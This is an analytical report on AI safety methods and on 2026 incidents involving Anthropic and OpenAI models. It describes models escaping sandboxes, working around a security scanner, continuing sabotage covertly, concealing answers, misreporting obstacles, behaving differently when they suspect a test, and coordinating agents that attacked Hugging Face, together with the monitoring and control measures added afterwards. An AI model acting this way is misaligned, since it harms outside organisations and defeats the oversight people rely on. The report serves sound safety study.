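Starting late also took far less compute. Each full pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip. At the same rate per token, the final stage would take about 36 hours, so a developer could test hundreds of late versions with the compute needed for one early version. For this property, starting late seems to have been less demanding, which is the opposite of what the retrofit claim predicts.

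The experiment tested which of two written options the models chose, not what they would do with real tools. Tice and colleagues did only one training run of each kind, so the two-point difference may be partly due to chance. The safety examples in post-training were mostly about misuse, which made them a weak baseline on questions about deception and power-seeking. Training on text about well-behaved AIs also did not prevent emergent misalignment.

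It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts under the heavier post-training that companies use. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a study of safety documents inserted between pretraining and post-training, describes the evidence as mixed. In some earlier work, the effects survived training by reward. In other work, they tended to disappear when developers trained the model to reason, and more realistic tests showed no clear improvement.

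### When in pretraining to begin

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when the safety measures began. They used the rewritten documents, refusals and warning tags from *Safety Pretraining*, and again trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model had these measures from the beginning, and two others got them after 20% and 60% of pretraining. A fourth model was trained only on safe text, without these measures.

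The best starting time depended on how the researchers used the model. With ordinary text generation, starting 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining produced the safest models, both straight after pretraining and after post-training. After further training on mathematics, starting at about 20% was best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was usually best, probably because the procedure relies on the model's ability to recognise when the warning tag fits, and an early start trains that ability for longer. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe straight after pretraining.

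Starting early did not reduce ordinary ability. The average score on seven tests was 37.2% for models that started at the beginning, 36.7% for those that started at 20% and 35.6% for those that started at 60%. Models that started earlier also answered harmless requests slightly more often under ordinary generation.

Sam and colleagues hypothesise that a model may benefit from learning how language works before it learns about harm, because it may learn only crude rules if the safety lessons come too soon. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises a different possibility, that such timing effects resemble critical periods in vision, when early experience has an unusually lasting influence.

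This is the most direct test of timing so far, but it doesn't test whether safety can be retrofitted to models already trained on unfiltered text. The models given safety measures later had been trained only on safe text until then, so they had no harmful behaviour to unlearn. The models given the measures earlier also saw more safety data. Sam and colleagues reply that the models with the most safety data were not consistently the safest, so quantity alone can't explain the results.

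A fairer test of the retrofit claim would give the same safety examples, in the same quantity, to different models at the start of pretraining, at the end of pretraining or in post-training. The models would all train on the same ordinary web text and go through the same later training. None of these experiments meets all these conditions. The late version in Tice and colleagues' experiment comes close, and its result is more impressive because it had less safety data than the early version.

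The results might also change with model size. Ji and colleagues found that larger models reverted towards their pretrained behaviour faster. If that trend continues at larger sizes, early measures may matter more in commercial models. Several leading developers have said that they filter harmful material from their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

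### Proving that a plan is safe

Changing the data still produces a network that nobody fully understands. Some researchers want to start from a different design, in which safety doesn't depend on what the network happened to learn. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system with three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
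- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** checks that the AI's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof that others can inspect.

Suppose an AI schedules power stations. The world model would contain equations for demand, weather and the flow of electricity, and the specification might say that the chance of overloading any line must stay below one in a million. For each schedule, the verifier would try to prove that

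*P*(overload | schedule, world model) ≤ 0.000001

If it succeeded, the operator could use the schedule. Otherwise, they would use a simpler one already known to be safe. Nobody would need to understand the AI that wrote the schedule, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

The main objection is that the proof applies to the world model, which may be wrong. If the equations ignore ice storms that bring down two lines at once, the grid can black out even though the proof is correct. Engineers have good models of power grids, but a general-purpose assistant would need a model of how people react to what it writes, and a mathematical definition of harming them. The specification can also leave out something that matters, just as a proxy can, and a capable planner looking for the best permitted plan may well find the gap. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for world models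 that express their own uncertainty, and for weaker guarantees where full proofs are out of reach. These allowances make the proposal more practical but reduce its advantage over ordinary testing.

Engineers have so far achieved mostly narrow results. They have proved that the core of one small operating system, seL4, matches its specification, and they have verified some properties of small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. These results fall far short of a guarantee for a general-purpose assistant. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded a programme, which Dalrymple led, to develop tools for the wider proposal.

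### An AI that explains but doesn't act

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also worked on the guaranteed-safe proposal, wants to remove the system's goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that explain the available data. The other would answer questions by weighing up the theories:

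*P*(answer | data) = sum over theories of *P*(theory | data) × *P*(answer | theory)

The system would treat what people write as evidence to explain, not as behaviour to copy. If a web page claims that a medicine is harmless, for example, the system should consider why someone wrote that, including whether they were selling it.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system to check the actions of ordinary AI agents. Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder, and there are two equally likely theories about what it contains. Under the first, it holds only temporary files and deleting it is harmless, while under the second there is a 20% chance that somebody needs it. The overall chance of harm is therefore 10%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the deletion. A system that relied on a single theory might have allowed it.

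An obvious objection is that people want agents and could easily turn a good predictor into one. A program could repeatedly query the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, then carry out that action. The design's safety therefore depends on people not using it this way. Training might also produce hidden goals even in a system meant only to predict, or the system's answers might influence the events they describe. Bengio and colleagues discuss these risks and propose training methods to reduce them, but whether the methods succeed can be tested only on a working system.

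Their paper describes a research plan rather than a finished system. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to pursue it. His earlier research on networks that sample many explanations in proportion to their probability provides some of the mathematical groundwork, but such sampling is much easier for small problems than for everything a general-purpose system has to understand.

Supporters present both designs as alternatives to patching finished models, but developers could also use either one to check a model that already exists. A verifier's checks don't depend on the AI being trustworthy, and a Scientist AI could screen the actions of an agent that someone else trained years earlier. The checker has to be ready before the agent gets access to anything important, but not before the agent is trained.

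## Observed misbehaviour of systems in use

Companies have given AI agents access to real computers without waiting for new designs. The failures that followed show the damage that unintended actions do outside tests, which experiments rarely capture. They also make it possible to study whether failures are becoming rarer, more severe, or both.

### The best-behaved model and the greatest risk

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of customers. In the system card, its published report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released, by a significant margin, on essentially every dimension it could measure. Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

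Anthropic explained this with a comparison to mountaineering. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the experienced guide for harder climbs in more remote places. Similarly, Mythos Preview was very good at breaking into computers, so a misjudged action could do more damage. It often solved problems in ways that users found hard to follow. And because it was reliable, people had reason to give it more access and check on it less.

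Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the comparison between AI and a climbing guide is faulty. A climber chooses a guide and accepts the risk, whereas they think people who depend on AI are more like airline passengers. They are right about who bears the risk, since the owners of the systems that AI agents broke into that summer had not chosen to use those agents. But their objection leaves Anthropic's main point intact, because an airline with safer planes can still have more deaths if it flies many more people over more dangerous terrain.

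### How often Mythos Preview did damage

Anthropic built a test for destructive actions, the behaviour that worried it most. The model takes over a half-finished job that is hard to complete without side effects, with little time and no person to ask. Another model simulates the results of its commands. Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3% of cases and was ineffective in another 0.5%, for example because it gave up without looking for a safe alternative.

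*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of the system card, reports combined failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. If destructive actions fell in proportion to all failures, Mythos Preview took about a tenth as many as Opus 4.6. Each destructive action by Mythos Preview would then have to do about ten times as much harm for expected harm per task to stay the same.

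A second test used real internal Anthropic coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. Anthropic cut off each session just before that point and had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 choose the next action. Mythos Preview chose destructive actions less often than Opus 4.6, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used.

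Mythos Preview did worse than its predecessors on one measure. Outside testers gave each model a record in which it appeared to have already begun compromising a piece of safety research, then let it continue. An early version of Mythos Preview carried on with the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When the early version carried on, its output did not match its written reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6, which suggests concealment. Multiplying these rates gives covert continuation in about 8% of cases for the early version and 0.15% for Opus 4.6, a fiftyfold difference. However, no version began such sabotage unprompted, so in practice this weakness would matter only if something else started the sabotage.

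Anthropic's review of the model's training measured attempts and successes separately, which is rare. The model tried to get round network restrictions and download material that would shorten its task in about 0.05% of training episodes, and succeeded in about 0.01%, or about one attempt in five.

### Incidents inside Anthropic

Anthropic's staff widely used earlier versions of Mythos Preview before the release. The company recorded a few dozen significant incidents, and nearly all of them, including all of the worst, involved those earlier versions.

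In one case, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job that was no longer useful. The model stopped all similar jobs, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it published internal technical material on a public website, although the user had wanted the material kept private. In a third, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a sandbox, an isolated computer set up for testing, and to send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

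There were also a few cases of concealment. One early version came across the exact answer to an estimation question by a method its instructions prohibited. It did not report this and wrote in its reasoning that its final answer should not be too accurate. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million sessions with its coding tool, and none by the final version.

Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned task in these cases rather than pursuing a hidden goal. The incidents therefore look like a milder version of Wiener's bottle factory.

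The incidents are weaker evidence of growing severity than they may seem. Anthropic writes that reckless actions by Mythos Preview tend to have more dramatic consequences than those of less capable models, but it publishes no measure of the damage for any model. It attributes the increase in incidents mainly to people using the model for more things, and to a lesser extent to earlier versions behaving slightly worse in this respect.

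Anthropic had tried to catch such problems beforehand by keeping a new model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team tested it, the first time it had done so. The tests missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only during monitored use. Long working sessions are hard to simulate, and rare failures show up only over many sessions. If a model fails badly once in 10,000 sessions, a test of 1,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of including a failure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz records that OpenAI's tests also missed unwanted behaviour, in a long-running model that kept trying where earlier models had given up.

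### From "very low" to "low"

In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating covers only the danger that a model widely used within a powerful organisation might act in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by altering the results of safety research. It excludes misuse and honest mistakes, so a model could regularly delete people's work by mistake with little effect on its rating.

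In June, Anthropic released the next model in the line, Mythos 5, together with Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards for general use. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for the pair that the risk "is low", and called this assessment unchanged. It also noted that general release created new ways for harm to arise. It added two to the six it had considered in April: a model might undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions within major governments.

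Anthropic raised its risk rating from very low to low in the card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. Opus 5.5 received the same rating later that month. Mythos 5.2 also received it in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

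The change from "very low" to "low" shows that Anthropic had been more confident in April than the later incidents justified. It doesn't show that the models got worse, because these ratings are judgements and their scope widened between April and June. The rating would probably have risen even if no new model had behaved differently, because one of the incidents had happened in January and nobody had noticed.

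Behaviour did not improve steadily either. Mythos 5 was more capable than Mythos Preview but behaved slightly worse in Anthropic's tests, at about the level of Opus 4.8. Its successors did much better on a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks could be solved only by leaving the sandbox, so the right response was usually to stop.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
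|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | 3.1% |

The rate fell to less than a twelfth of its earlier level in five months, while Anthropic's models became more capable. This is good evidence against the claim that more capable models must attempt misbehaviour more often. It is little evidence for or against the claim that the same flaw becomes more dangerous in a more capable model, because Anthropic was working to remove the flaw.

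Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, measured how often different companies' models exploited gaps in a scoring system across 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8% and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. The rate was far higher for Grok 4.7, from SpaceXAI (50.9%), and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google DeepMind (62.8%). These models differ in capability, but hardly by enough to explain a gap of that size, so much depends on training. Failures of this kind may be getting rarer at OpenAI and Anthropic but not at every company.

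### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that the agents were probably its own, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* it published the following month.

OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity evaluation to test how well they could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. About 1,200 agents were working on it, supposedly in isolation from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

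METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed primarily at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked, and that stealing the answers was not the main motive. This fits the pattern of a wrong proxy, because the score was supposed to measure hacking skill, but information about the scorer can raise a score without any increase in skill. Hugging Face was in the agents' way, and their apparent lack of hostility towards the company made little difference to it.

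The number of agents matters as much as their motive, which tests can miss because they usually examine one agent at a time. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of starting an attack. If the agents are isolated, one or two will attack on average. If they can communicate, and 700 join whenever any agent starts, there is still about a 30% chance that nothing happens, but the average number of attackers rises to about 490. Each agent is equally likely to start an attack in both cases, yet the harm might be hundreds of times greater when they communicate, although 700 agents attacking the same company won't necessarily do 700 times the damage of one.

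The agents in this incident shared a model and read one another's messages, so their decisions weren't independent. It may be more accurate to count the incident as one very large failure than as 700 separate ones. It also doesn't show that 58% of such agents will attack a company if they get the chance.

The dates also support Wiener's warning that an off switch is useful only to an operator who knows when to press it. OpenAI identified its agents' role a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim announced it.

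### Other breaches during security tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and it later found a fourth. Anthropic's fuller assessment describes a common cause. In each case, an outside partner had built an exercise in which the model had to retrieve secret text from a fictional target. The model was told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open.

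The models responded to this in different ways:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that it had found a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- **An internal research model** tested whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised its mistake.
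- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **An early version of Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

Anthropic at first described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. It then reran parts of the Mythos 5 session with altered evidence. The model's behaviour did not change much when the evidence that the targets were real was made clearer, and the model stopped only when that evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise the same computer outputs as real when shown them without the earlier context. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning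 had been biased towards whatever let it continue.

A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is fictional has made an honest mistake, and better judgement should correct it. But if the model believes this because it is driven to finish the task, the problem is its aim, and better reasoning may only produce better excuses. Opus 4.7's behaviour seems closer to an honest mistake, because the model attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

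The internal model's decision to stop is also less reassuring than it looks, because when Anthropic reran the session from earlier points, the model continued the attack most of the time.

Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident to compare models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The newer models always correctly stated first that the environment was simulated, so this test doesn't show how they would treat a real target.

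The AISI security challenge that accidentally reached real targets was a similar case. Its 19 unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs.

### Rarer, more severe, or both?

The breaches can look common or extremely rare, depending on the total they are divided by. Anthropic's four incidents took place in seven runs. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 records of security tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and later widened the search to 481 million records of many kinds.

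| What counts as an occasion | Runs with unauthorised actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A run of AISI's challenge | 10 of 122 | 1 in 12 |
| A record in Anthropic's first search | 6 of about 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| A record in Anthropic's wider search | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

The most important rate is how often a model attacks when it has a real opportunity and a reason to, and none of these figures measures it. Most of the 481 million records contained no such opportunity. AISI's figure comes closer, but it covers one challenge and mostly one model. The rate for OpenAI's incident depends on whether the denominator is 1,200 agents, one evaluation, or all the evaluations OpenAI has ever run.

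The tests also differed from ordinary use in ways that made harm more likely. In the exercises, Anthropic's models were told to attack something, and Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block such work. Anthropic believes the same behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for an attack, and that its safeguards would provide further protection. Both points are reasonable, and they make the breaches a poor guide to what an office worker should expect from an assistant. But developers run such tests on every new model, so testing is a regular use of these systems, and in this case it harmed outsiders.

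Most of this evidence comes from the companies that built the models, and they have some reason to play down the incidents. Anthropic's first account of its breaches was more favourable to its models than its second, but Anthropic did publish the correction, along with many unflattering details. Outside investigation helps, and METR has also begun one at Anthropic, with access to staff and to records beyond those of the incidents. Failures that nobody has noticed remain a problem. Anthropic checked whether one of its new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have caught the breaches. The monitor would have missed the one by Mythos 5, because it too accepted the model's claims about a simulation.

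Unnoticed failures also make trends hard to judge. Companies disclosed many more serious incidents in the summer of 2026 than before, but they were also looking much harder for them. Anthropic did not find its January breach until August. Earlier, weaker models may have done similar things that nobody looked for, although they would have succeeded less often.

Wider use can also lead to more incidents, even when a model misbehaves less often per task. Anthropic says it used Mythos Preview more broadly than earlier models, with more access and less supervision. Some of the growth in harm therefore comes from how people choose to use the model, and they could reverse that growth without changing the model itself.

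On most tests that allow a comparison, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI misbehave less often than those of a year earlier, though Mythos 5 is a clear exception. These results reflect a wider improvement only if models behave in tests as they do elsewhere. Meanwhile, the worst known failures have become more serious, going from lost work inside a company to break-ins at other organisations, which required skills that earlier models lacked. The evidence for this increase in severity is a handful of incidents, with no common measure of the damage.

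### Models that recognise tests

AISI's caution about models that recognise a simulation applies to many of these measurements. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs that the model was considering whether it was in a test in about 29% of the records from its main set of behavioural tests. The more often a model suspects a test, the more its measured rate of destructive behaviour can understate its rate when it doesn't. In the worst case, a model never does anything destructive when it suspects a test. If its measured rate is 0.3% and it suspects a test 29% of the time, its rate the rest of the time is 0.3% ÷ 0.71, or about 0.4%, which is close to the measured rate. If it suspects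 a test 95% of the time, the rate becomes 0.3% ÷ 0.05, or 6%, which is twenty times the measured rate. The correction could also be larger at 29% if the suspicion is concentrated in the most dangerous scenarios, as Verma and Tkeshelashvili say it was.

The share seems to be rising. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which did best in the sandbox test, also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

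One concern is that models may behave better when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick outside experiment in which models were given a task with a tempting shortcut, with or without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated less than Fable 5.1 without the line, so some of its improvement seems genuine.

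Recognising a test can also lead a model to behave worse than it would in real use. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the test. The gap was 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real sessions, the models wrote that they were being tested.

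The results seem to have depended on what the models guessed the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they mistook a genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then told the models about the test. Saying only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference, while naming the right or the wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The line that peralice added included both a mention of a benchmark and a description of what it measured, so the description may account for most of its effect.

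The test cases only approximately matched real sessions, and the study covers six models from one company and one kind of test. But it shows that recognising a test does not always make a model look safer than it is. A measured rate may be too high or too low, and a developer may not know which.

OpenAI drew a similar conclusion in a post of 3 December 2026. According to Infobae, it wrote that each generation of its models is better at recognising tests, and that details which seemed realistic to one generation can look artificial to the next. Models can recognise even a replay of real conversations as a test if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. OpenAI therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and with auditing agents that search for failures. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them and fabricating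 records. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* points out that the agents' results depend on how much access and computing power they have, and do not show how often such behaviour occurs in real use.

This makes it hard to interpret similar test scores from successive models. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. But Hsu and Arnesen's results leave open the possibility that the newer model behaves better in real use than its scores suggest. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare the two models on the same kinds of real work, but people ask them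 to do different things, which brings back the problem of denominators.

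## Safeguards developers added late

When monitoring reveals a failure that tests missed, the developer has to repair something that people already use or build on. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic described several such repairs, and one delay meant to avoid them. Nearly all of this information comes from the two companies, which also judged whether their own measures worked.

### OpenAI's long-running model

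In spring 2026, OpenAI had a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring, and the model misbehaved in ways the tests had not covered. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI posted on 20 July 2026, describes the failures and the repair.

Earlier models had given up when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one evaluation, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to report this only on OpenAI's internal chat, but it followed the contest's rules, which called for a public submission. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other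 contestants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cited it. The leak seems to have harmed nobody, but OpenAI could not have undone it if the contents had been dangerous.

In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model worked around the scanner and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI's controls mostly checked one action at a time, so each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

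OpenAI withdrew access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models got worse at retaining instructions during long sessions, and trained this model to retain them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it until the user has looked, and made the model's actions easier for users to inspect. The memory training addresses cases where the model loses track of an instruction, which is close to an honest mistake. It doesn't obviously help when a model writes that it is getting round a restriction, so the monitor matters more in those cases.

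OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. But a small replay can't establish much about rare failures, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour, so in some replays there may have been nothing for the monitor to catch.

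Some of the misses were harmless partly by luck. In one, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. In another, it tried without good reason to get into other OpenAI employees' machines and failed. Both were attempts in the sense used earlier, and a more capable successor might succeed.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It lost some weeks of use to the repair, and the first version of the safeguards, which was deliberately cautious, caused a number of unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI gave no figure for either. The sequence is close to Sam Bowman's catch-and-correct method, and it worked as well as it did because OpenAI had limited and monitored the model's use before it knew what would go wrong.

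### A research environment rebuilt after July

OpenAI published that post on the day it found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The agents were running without the usual safeguards because OpenAI expected their sandbox to contain them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it already used for its products and said it believed they would have prevented the attack (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)).

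OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work where they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. It put stricter controls on Astra too.

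OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company paused reward training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reward-training run stayed on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its training systems, extended its monitoring and did more alignment training. Many Astra experiments stayed paused longer, until staff could move them to the more secure environment.

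OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the model activity it covers, though this varies a good deal between kinds of work. Detectors that need little computation run all the time and pass anything suspicious to more thorough ones that need more. At the 20% rate, monitoring takes about 20 of every 120 units of computation, so a developer with a fixed supply of chips can do about a sixth less of the monitored work.

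Monitoring has this ongoing 20% overhead whether a developer starts it early or late, so the figure is little evidence about retrofitting. Starting late caused other problems. Researchers had built their experiments for a less restricted environment, and OpenAI had to stop, change and move them, with what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". The attack on Hugging Face had also already happened.

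OpenAI aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing a concern. For the most serious alarms, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A bad run might therefore continue for about an hour, which is much shorter than the three days of the July attack, but the long-running model needed only an hour to find its way out of a sandbox.

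### The September pause and the offline rule

The August repairs soon failed. OpenAI had by then replaced the live internet in frontier training with an "offline world" of saved web pages, where models could practise browsing. On 20 September, a model exploited a configuration error to get outside it and reach an external chatbot. OpenAI paused frontier training again and resumed on 1 October, according to its statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026).

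During this second pause, OpenAI had teams of its most skilled cyber models look for weaknesses in its research environment. It had kept a few outside connections to services for tasks such as logging and authentication, and the models found flaws in almost all of these services, Business Standard reports. They also found ways to escape the virtual machines that isolate them and to communicate secretly with one another. They did not find a route to the internet that they could easily use without being detected by the monitors. OpenAI fixed flaws in its own systems and contributed fixes to software that others use.

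The number of gaps found after a summer of hardening shows how incomplete the earlier repair was, but also that the search was thorough. The same skills that make a model hard to contain made it good at finding the gaps. A stronger successor may find gaps that today's models cannot, and OpenAI has reserved computing power to keep searching.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it would continue to train frontier models without internet access, and confirmed the rule on 18 November in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. The internet rule will last until better safeguards justify wider access, but OpenAI did not say what those safeguards would have to achieve (Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

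OpenAI says that training and most testing don't need the live internet, so the rule may be only a small burden. But the rule could make training differ more from real use, because customers will give these models access to real websites. Models that are good at recognising tests may also detect that a saved copy of the web never changes.

### The release OpenAI gave up

In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes remarks about the model that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, made to the *Wall Street Journal*. Jain said it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

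OpenAI plans to keep the same base model and train it further with reinforcement learning, so it lost a release and the post-training behind it, but not the pretraining. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The tests kept a worse-behaved model from customers, but OpenAI had not yet shown that more post-training could correct the fault.

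Each of these decisions also delayed OpenAI relative to its competitors. On 30 November, the company cited the competitive disadvantage from the September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It proposed that all developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with showing that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

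In early September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, had commented on the industry's temporary slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) that the world needed predictable pacing that others could verify, and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls. OpenAI's offline rule is the kind of preventive control he wanted, but the company still decided on its pauses alone, mostly after something had gone wrong.

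### Anthropic's delay before pretraining

Anthropic acted at an earlier stage, before pretraining. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would start pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic had disclosed several breaches by its models that summer, so the decision still followed past accidents.

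Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The company had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It was also improving its pretraining data and the environments in which models learn by reward. Before adopting a major new algorithm, it would check whether the algorithm was safe and left the resulting model easy to monitor.

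Much of this protects the model's weights from theft, which is a defence against misuse. *Tech Trenches' Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors on 26 October, giving protection against theft as the purpose. The November essay added alignment as a reason. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the six weeks will go towards preventing unintended behaviour.

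The work on pretraining data depends most on timing. Once pretraining is under way, a developer who wants different data has to accept what the model has already learned or start again. In experiments on small models, filtering out dangerous facts before pretraining had advantages that later methods lacked, but stories about well-behaved AIs worked almost as well when added after pretraining.

Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in six weeks as it had previously made in twelve. But the delay applied to one stage of one model, and Anthropic kept releasing others. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out on 9 November.

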